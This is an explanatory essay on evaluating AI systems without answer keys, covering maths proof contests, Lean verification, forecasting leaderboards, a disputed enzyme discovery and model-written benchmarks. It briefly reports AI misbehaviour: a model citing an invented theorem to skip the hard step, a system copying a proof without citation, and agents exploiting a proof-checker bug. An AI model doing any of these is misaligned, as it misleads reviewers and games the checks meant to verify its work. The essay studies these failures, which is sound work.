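| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil and Moonshot are programs that repeatedly call ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and check its work. ProofCouncil also uses other models. Momus is built on a Google model, and technical faults corrupted some of its runs.

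ProofCouncil's row adds up to nine because errors on OpenAI's servers left it without an answer to Problem 6. It passed six of the other nine problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives its score as "six or seven" and attributes the range to answers on the edge of the pass mark. But the published verdicts are definite and include six passes, so the lost answer better explains the seventh. The organisers thought that answer would plausibly have been essentially flawless, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 was, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. Their October announcement credits ProofCouncil with two more correct answers than in June, for a total of nine, which implies a June score of seven.

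Problem 3 shows why Howlett is right that the pass mark could be blurry. It concerns coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. The task is to find every *p* for which, whatever the weights, the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The proposers had proved that this holds for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed the idea behind their proof, but proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family of fractions that appears to be new. Both answers are incomplete, and neither contains the other. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so ProofCouncil passed, but an evaluator who compared its answer with the proposers' would have found almost no overlap.

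Problem 5 is a clearer example. ProofCouncil proved the theorem by a different route from the authors' and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Even though a human proof already existed, the referees were judging the correctness of a different one, which an answer key can't do.

Checking the proofs was hard work. The models tended to handle routine steps in great detail and rush through the difficult ones. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper doesn't contain that theorem, which was practically the statement the model had been asked to prove. On Problem 5, it quoted a result as true everywhere when it is only true *almost* everywhere, an error that a non-expert would struggle to find. On Problem 8, the referees spent a long time trying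 to fill a gap in ProofCouncil's proof. They think the missing claim is probably true, but proving it would take substantial work.

Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". It took thirty specialists to check 39 answers, 22 of which failed, though checking a written proof may be easier than finding one.

The referee reports can now serve as another kind of answer key. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses them to test programs that check proofs. The researchers blocked the First Proof website so that the programs couldn't look up the verdicts. They also added a step that checks whether a proof addresses the assigned problem. This step matters for answers like Moonshot's to Problem 4, which proved a different, weaker theorem.

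### The third round

In October 2026 First Proof repeated the test with ten new problems, whose proofs could be up to 12 pages long. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine at a cost of $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven at a cost of $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in every answer.

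ProofCouncil had also changed. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the models ProofCouncil now calls include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The rise from June probably reflects real progress, but ten problems alone are too few to establish that. A system that solves 70% of such problems on average would get nine or more of ten right about 15% of the time, and the two sets may not have been equally hard.

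This round also deducted points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a system should answer only when it estimates a better than even chance of being right. That should save referees from reading some hopeless proofs, but it also makes the score depend partly on how well a system assesses its own work.

### Questions that nobody answered

First Proof was written by people who at least knew which statements were true. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was built without that knowledge, from questions that had no answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The selection started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites.

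Simple rules removed 99% of the questions. A question had to be at least two years old and have enough views and votes by its site's standards, which suggests that people had tried it or at least wanted to know the answer. Next, GPT-4o attempted each remaining question, and another OpenAI model judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective, and how likely the attempt was to be correct. This reduced 33,916 questions to 7,685, from which human reviewers chose 500.

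An unanswered question isn't necessarily unsolved. Some of the 500 ask for the title of a science-fiction book from a half-remembered plot, which someone who has read the book could answer immediately. Nie and colleagues accept that some questions may have answers elsewhere, but point out that a correct answer would still be useful to whoever asked.

Model judges called *validators* first check the answers. A validator might check an answer's facts and logic, or work backwards from the answer to see whether it fits the question. It can repeat the check several times and pass an answer only if every verdict is favourable. The best model's answers passed on 15% of the questions. People then review the passing answers on a public website, and have confirmed some as correct.

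Nie and colleagues say that the validators' main goal is to rule out wrong answers, not to prove that an answer is right. One reason is that an answer with no known error may still be wrong. Another is that when few answers are right, a validator's rejections can be much more reliable than its approvals. Suppose a model answers all 500 questions and gets 10 right. A validator that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will pass 8 right answers and 49 wrong ones, and reject 2 right answers and 441 wrong ones. More than 99% of its rejections are correct, but only about one in seven of the answers it passes is right. That fraction falls further as right answers become rarer.

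Requiring three favourable verdicts would help a great deal if the verdicts were independent, because about five correct answers would pass and, on average, only 0.5 wrong ones. But the verdicts come from the same or similar models, so a plausible mistake that gets past one check may well get past the others. The stricter rule also rejects half of the correct answers, which matters when there are only ten.

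Validators have to be tested on questions with known answers, and Nie and colleagues used Humanity's Last Exam. As models improved, their ability to judge answers grew faster than their ability to produce them, which supports the method. However, experts dispute about 15% of the exam's answer key, which makes it a flawed test of validators. The result also provides little evidence about how validators perform on questions too hard for the people who wrote the exam.

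Open conjectures in mathematics have usually received more serious attention than a question on a website. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 of them, and GPT-6 Astra solved two when it was run on the full set with a fixed budget. The fixed budget makes it possible to compare models, but because GPT-6 Astra solved so few, another model would have to solve many more before anyone could be confident it was better.

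### What a proof checker guarantees

Nobody has to referee the steps of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can check them. In Lean this works roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language. Every term in it needs a definition, which rests on simpler definitions and in the end on a few basic axioms.
2. A person or a model writes the proof in the same language.
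3. A small program called the *kernel* goes through the proof and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules.
4. Lean can then list the axioms that the proof used. If the author skipped a step, the gap appears in this list as an extra assumption.

If the kernel accepts the proof and the list of axioms it uses contains only the standard ones, the formal statement follows from those axioms, even if nobody understands the proof. The kernel could have a bug, and AI agents have exploited one in a proof checker before, but a bug is much less likely to go unnoticed if a second checker written by other people also checks the proof.

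This removes most of the referees' work in First Proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's invented theorem would have failed immediately, because Lean doesn't accept a citation in place of a proof.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. One way to write it is that for every number *N* there is a prime *p* greater than *N* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the author forgets "greater than *N*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *N*. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might announce that the conjecture had been proved.

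A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually far shorter than the proof, and they don't get longer when the proof does. Someone who could never have found a thousand-page proof may still be able to check the half page stating what it proves. In an unfamiliar field, though, judging the definitions can take expertise.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In First Proof's second round, three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting the author's own earlier proof of a related theorem. ProofCouncil copied parts of that proof line by line, including the diagram labels, without citing it. The mathematics was correct and Lean would have accepted it, but the organisers say that a journal would probably have rejected the paper immediately if a human had submitted it. No checker can measure whether a theorem matters either, since a new proof that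 one very large number is even would pass as easily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version.

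Nobody could have put this proof in an answer key, but the Lean version made it possible to check at once. OpenAI says that its agents took 88 hours to find the proof and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it. If GPT-6 Astra had mistranslated the argument, Lean's kernel would have rejected it. The main risk in using one model to translate another's proof is a mistranslated theorem, because the kernel can't detect that the Lean statement differs from the original.

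The exact statement matters even if the translation is perfect. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements as a solution. Under A and B, the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, the flow can break down, but a smooth outside force is allowed. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims C and D, with such a force. That answers the question as the institute posed it. But someone who reads that "Navier–Stokes is solved" might wrongly think the proof shows that the flow can break down without an outside force.

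Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the matter as settled on the day of the announcement, though this was controversial. Mint wrote that independent mathematicians still had to examine the proof. In late November, Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it as "formally verified progress" on the problem, which is more cautious than calling it a solution.

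The controversy was about where the ideas came from. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster says he and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had studied related problems for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says it began its own effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

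Even when a problem has no published solution, part of one can leak from somebody's draft. A leak doesn't affect whether a model's proof is correct, but it does affect what the proof shows about the model. Even a rumour of a partial solution helps, because a company can infer that the problem is probably within reach and worth a large amount of computing power. First Proof's organisers could guard against leaks because they knew who had the answers, but nobody knows everyone who is close to solving a truly open problem.

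### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) looked at the collection four days later. The manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

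Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Mathematicians must check the other 58%, more than 200 results, by reading them, which will take a long time if First Proof is any guide. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics, but these counts include only errors found within days.

No one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems, either. Until someone does, a Lean proof in the collection correctly proves its formal statement but may not solve the original problem. Checking the statements is much less work than refereeing 372 papers, and people can divide it up, but each check still needs someone who knows the problem well enough to notice a missing condition.

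The headline number therefore depends on what one counts. There are 372 problems with some result, about 234 with a claimed full solution, and about 156 results with a complete Lean proof. The overlap between the last two groups could be from 18 to 156. A strict count would include only problems with a full solution, a complete Lean proof and a confirmed statement, and there were none on 10 October.

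OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with a summary of the model's attempts. Without this material, outsiders can still check whether a proof is right, but they can't tell how much help the model had. That was also the complaint about OpenAI's entry in First Proof's first round.

### Counting solved problems

Even if mathematicians eventually confirm all 372, it would be hard to say how much better the model is than one that had solved 200. A count gives every problem equal weight, and nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it.

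People's own experience is a poor substitute. In First Proof's second round, some authors said beforehand how long their problem had taken them.

| Problem | Authors' time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (topology) | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability) | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (geometry) | about two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random equations) | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattices) | 4–5 months | 2 of 3 |

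Two mathematicians needed months of serious effort to solve Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which one person had solved in two weeks while doing other things. For truly open problems, we don't even know how long a person would need. A conjecture may have stayed open for fifty years because it is extremely hard, or because nobody has worked on it for long.

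Success rates have the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős set. OpenAI's unreleased model produced results on about 9% of its 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. These figures come from different lists and budgets, so they can't show which model is better. A count also treats each result as one solved problem, although the effort involved varies enormously. According to Mint, around 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes at once, which over 88 hours could amount to 880,000 agent-hours. The October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each.

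*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay on how mathematicians should respond to AI tools, makes the deliberately vague conjecture that *some* AI tools will accomplish *some* research tasks in *some* fields, at *some* expense, with *some* human supervision and *some* success rate. A count of solved problems leaves nearly all of these details unspecified.

Open problems also become less useful for comparing models once their solutions are published. Suppose one model solves the 30 easiest problems on a list of 100, and its developer publishes the proofs. A month later, a better model that could also have solved those 30 solves ten of the remaining 70. In a count of new solutions, the weaker model leads 30 to 10. Testing the newer model on the full list doesn't fix this, because it may have had access to the published proofs.

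A fair comparison would give several models the same new problems at the same time, with the same budget, before anyone publishes a solution. First Proof comes close, though its budgets differ widely and it uses problems that people have already solved. Such a test can rank only the models it includes, so comparing this year's models with next year's would require running the older ones on the new problems, which is possible only while their developers keep them available.

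Even a perfect scale for grading proofs would leave out much of what mathematicians do. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about such spaces and Richard Hamilton had invented the technique that Perelman used. A count of solved problems would include only Perelman's contribution. First Proof's organisers consider finding good questions and concepts at least as important as proving theorems, but they say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether a model can do this.

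## Forecasts and laboratory findings, where the answer comes later

If a model predicts an election result or claims that a stretch of viral DNA edits genes, people have to wait for the vote or an experiment to learn whether it is right. Nobody has to write the answer down beforehand, and the person who records it can be less capable than the model. Forecasting contests regularly test predictions this way. An experiment can show whether a scientific claim is true, but not whether the model was the first to make it.

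### Scoring a probability

A forecaster gives a probability *q* that something will happen. Once people know the outcome *o*, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the *Brier score* is

(*q* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says so, she scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to look bold, she expects a worse score, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. She would get the same score by saying 50%, so exaggerating cancels the benefit of what she knew.

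Because the score squares the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes. Without the squaring, if she believed an event was 70% likely, she would expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70% and a better (lower) score of 0.30 by saying 100%.

More generally, if the true chance is *p*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

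which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The last term is bad luck that no forecaster can avoid, and it is the same for everyone who answers the question. The expected difference between two forecasters therefore depends only on how far each is from *p*, even though nobody ever learns what *p* was. A forecaster better than any human would still get a better score on average. But because nobody knows *p*, nobody knows the best achievable score either, or how close the leading systems are to it.

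### Have AI systems caught up with the best people?

The strongest human forecasters are called *superforecasters*. A 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with AI systems on two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on or forecast events. A program generates dataset questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the institute reported that superforecasters outperformed every model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap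 on Human Superforecasters*, put their lead at 0.017, about a year of progress for the models. It projected that models would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI models had probably matched superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from the startup Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

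A comparison can miss a real difference between forecasters, especially when it uses few questions. Suppose the true probability is 50% on every question, and one forecaster always says 50% while another always says 63%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of 0.13², or 0.017, the same as the superforecasters' earlier lead. Yet the second forecaster scores better on half of the questions. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.13, so it takes about 235 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Halving the gap in scores doubles the number of questions needed. Questions about share prices are not independent, because many shares fall on the same day.

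The superforecasters were scored on 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, and the overall score weights the two kinds equally. With 57 questions as uncertain as those in the example, the standard error would be 0.017, as large as the gap.

The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones models answer now. ForecastBench adjusts for this on market questions by subtracting the squared error of the market price from each forecaster's score. In 2024, the superforecasters' squared error was 0.017 lower than the market price's. Comparing that margin with a model's margin in 2026 assumes the markets are about as accurate now as they were then.

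Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses superforecasters who last took part two years ago. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters whom the company surveyed added that many questions reward access to data and that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

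The Metaculus Cup avoids the extrapolation because people and AI systems enter the same contest. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Three places in the top five are harder to attribute to luck than a single win, but systems built on similar language models probably make similar mistakes, so the three results aren't independent.

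Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. It notes that an AI system can do a person's week of research in half an hour. The human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000, which gave them little reason to spend a week on each question. The result is therefore good evidence that AI systems beat people who put in a normal amount of effort, but weaker evidence about a well-paid team of superforecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) expected AI to overtake its professional forecasters only by mid-2027.

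Betting is another test of forecasting skill. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, while another firm, FutureSearch, has made 6% on $100,000 since June. The smaller return may be the better guide to skill, because the larger one was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history and so is an extreme result among a very large group of traders.

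### The price of waiting

ForecastBench ranks a new system only after 50 days, because its operators found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025, so it could not appear on the leaderboard until 20 October. A preliminary ranking takes about ten days, but it covers only dataset questions that resolve quickly. Forecasts for 2040 can't help anyone choose between this year's models, because the outcomes won't be known in time. Consistency checks give an immediate result, but they can only detect forecasts that contradict one another.

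Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about past events. They give a system a snapshot of the information available before an event, record its forecast, then change the instructions and try again, which no human forecaster could do. But the language model may have read about the outcome in training, and a search tool may return an old article that someone has since updated. Even the choice of question can reveal the answer, since people rarely ask whether a particular bank failed in a given week unless it did.

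A question about the future has no answer to leak, but a model can still copy someone else's good forecast. On ForecastBench's market questions, a system with no forecasting ability could repeat the market price and get a respectable adjusted score of about 0.077, compared with 0.060 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

The method also works only for questions that events will settle. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but says policymakers need answers to conditional ones, such as how cutting police budgets would affect crime. Events can't settle such a question, because a city either makes the cut or doesn't, and nobody can observe what crime would have been under the other choice. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at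 conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought top superforecasters were still ahead on them. A high rank on a leaderboard of ordinary questions could easily hide that weakness.

### A disputed enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

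Anthropic told its Claude models to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

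Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years and had been sharing its work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The dispute mixes up three questions that require different evidence: whether the finding is true, whether it is new, and who made it.

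Part of the finding is well supported. Anyone can look up the repeats in the databases. Data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, and Anthropic's scientists saw the same when they put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria. But Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* notes that the scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. Nobody knows what the system does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but only more experiments can resolve that forecast.

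Its novelty depends on what counts as known. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claims only to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein beside it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Mestre says he found the system in 2022 and its RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He told CNN that Anthropic's result is "essentially the same finding", as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports. Anthropic replies that it knows of no earlier publication. Both can be right, because Mestre hadn't published his work, so a literature search, the usual way for a person or a model to check novelty, could not have found it.

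Laboratory tests can't settle who made the discovery. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude. He fears that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists can't see them. Mestre also points out that his group had analysed the same 2022 data, but this is weak evidence of copying, since the dataset is public and anyone studying these viruses might use it. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes it more plausible that several groups were close to the result.

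It could help to have another company's model, trained before the announcement and cut off from the internet, run the same search. If it found the repeats, that would show that a model didn't need Mestre's drafts, but Claude could still have used them. Tristan Buckmaster had raised the same worry about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

Anthropic's scientists chose which family of enzymes to search and did all the laboratory work. One success, picked from 20 candidates, doesn't give a success rate, so comparing Claude with another model or with a biologist would require following up the other 19 too.

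### Unpublished research as a test

It is much easier to establish who already knew an unpublished answer when the people who have it take part in the test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then graded what the agents wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

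One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on its own running costs, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

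The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented computers and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The authors also thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents lacked judgment about what to do next. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for offered no advantage. One of the original authors called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

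The agents also had AI reviewers, which noted many of the faults that the human authors later found. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewer's record therefore doesn't show that models can judge research better than they can do it.

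Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and might have favoured their own way of answering the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they say so in the paper. The researchers reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures, although that model used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. Newer models may do better.

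Ordinary peer review is hardly a more reliable standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Shadow evaluation works here because the graders knew more about the question than the agent did. If an agent wrote a better paper than theirs, using an approach they hadn't considered, they might need months to recognise that it was better, because other researchers would have to try to reproduce the result and build on it.

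### Rediscovering what people already know

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested avoiding that wait by training a model only on texts from before about 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Such a test would remove most of the uncertainty in the enzyme case, because people already know that the theory is true and the model could not have read about it.

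That last condition is hard to guarantee. A scan of an 1890 book may include a modern introduction, and library records often give the wrong date. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on sample conversations, which can contain modern knowledge if a modern model writes them. The examiners also know the answer, so their questions may contain hints. For example, asking in 1911 whether gravity bends light would already point towards the theory.

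The publication date of a recent discovery is a poor guide to when the information became available. Mestre's finding existed in drafts for years before anyone announced it. Kirgis and colleagues cite another 2026 project in which agents wrote natural science papers and experts compared them with the originals. Those originals were already published, so the agents could have done well from memory.

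The closest thing to a successful attempt used a much simpler model. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a program on the abstracts of scientific papers published up to a given year. The program learned which words appear in similar contexts. The researchers then took materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity, and ranked them by how close their names were to the word "thermoelectric". Over the next five years, scientists were about eight times as likely to study a top-50 material as a thermoelectric than a random unstudied one. Training from scratch on dated abstracts left little room for leakage. However, the test measured which materials scientists went on to study, not whether those materials worked.

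There may not be enough writing from before 1913 to do this with a capable language model. Ranke-4B, a family of models that researchers built for studying history, includes a version trained only on texts from before that year. It has about four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. If it failed to find general relativity, we would still know little about whether a stronger model could.

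A success would also need careful interpretation. A model that proposed a thousand theories might include the right one by accident, so examiners would have to count the wrong ones as well. The test would also use general relativity as its answer key, so a model that produced a different theory that explained the same observations equally well would fail unless the examiners could recognise its merits.

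## Tests that models set for one another

People may fail to recognise the merits of a theory that no person has thought of, but another model might at least find its mistakes. Models could also write questions that are too hard for people to write. But, as *Ask-E* pointed out, a test that a model writes may only measure weaker models, and its answers may be wrong.

In 2026, two research groups proposed ways to test models without a trusted answer key by having them write questions for one another. In Marro and colleagues' protocol, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, an answer stands unless a critic can point to a specific error. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues) presents SepaRank, which rewards a model for writing questions that make other models disagree.

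### Answers that stand until someone finds an error

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking is meant for tasks where people can't check a whole answer, so they only have to confirm specific errors. The evidence for an error, such as a counterexample, a failed software test or a slip in the algebra, is called a *witness*. The method therefore suits fields where a wrong answer usually contains a flaw that someone can point to. Marro and colleagues tried it only on mathematics, and they warn against extending it to creative writing or policy analysis.

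Each contest involves two models. The *benchmarker* writes a question, the *answerer* replies, and the benchmarker looks for errors in the reply. Models can make three kinds of critique.

| Critique | What the critic has to show | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A specific error in the answer | The answerer loses |
| Obscurity | A gap that stops anyone from checking the answer in reasonable time | The answerer loses |
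| Ill-posedness | An ambiguity, contradiction or omission in the question that affects the answer | The question doesn't count |

The rule on obscurity stops a model from winning with a proof that nobody can follow. But a model also loses if its proof is correct and too hard to follow, so the ratings partly measure how well a model explains its proofs.

A benchmarker could still win every time by asking impossible questions. To prevent this, it must first answer its own question, and every other model may critique both the question and the answer. A single successful critique removes the question. The screen for Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models got wrong, which raised the share of questions with faulty answer keys. This filter should lower that share, because it keeps only questions with an answer that no model could fault.

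When a benchmarker criticises a reply, the two models can debate the point for up to five turns each. The models that aren't involved then vote. If they all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides, and if the person can't, the contest doesn't count.

One dispute was about how to measure the size of an operator, a mathematical object that stretches space by certain amounts called eigenvalues. The answerer had used the name "trace norm" for the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The trace norm is actually the sum of their absolute values. For eigenvalues of 3 and 4, the trace norm is 7 and the other formula gives 5. The answerer conceded, and every judge except GPT-3.5 upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 explained that the critique was valid but then chose the verdict that rejects it. To settle the dispute, a person needed to know the definitions of the two norms but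 didn't have to check the rest of the answer.

### Turning disputes into ratings

The results go into a version of the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind chess ratings, with a question in place of one of the players:

P(answer stands) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

β is the answerer's strength and α is the benchmarker's. δ is how much harder this question is than the benchmarker's usual ones. If β is 2 and α and δ are both 0.5, the difference is 1 and the answer has a 73% chance of standing. If δ rises to 2.5, the difference is −1 and the chance falls to 27%. One unit on this scale is worth about 174 Elo points.

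A statistical model estimates each question's difficulty from which AI models failed it, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard. But each question provides little data. If every AI model answered one correctly, the data alone would imply that it was infinitely easy, so Marro and colleagues assume that extreme values are unlikely.

α combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors. Marro and colleagues considered rating them separately but found that the results can't distinguish them. If an answer survives, the question may have been easy, or the critic may have missed a mistake. The first explanation should lower the benchmarker's rating as a writer, and the second should lower its rating as a critic. They therefore advise against treating α as a general ability, but think β has a clearer meaning.

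### Eight models and 352 questions

The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each had to write one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, for a total of 352, and had up to five attempts to get each question through the filter. The filter passed 271 questions. The four strongest models wrote a passing question in every field, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight. The seven other models then attempted each question, which gave 1,897 results.

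The benchmarkers criticised about 620 of the replies. Panels of models upheld 566 of these critiques and rejected 10. The other 44 went to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, who also ruled on 17 claims about the questions or the benchmarkers' own answers, and on 125 claims from earlier trials and discarded questions. They spent about 90 hours in total, or roughly half an hour per claim. The models cost about $3,300 to run.

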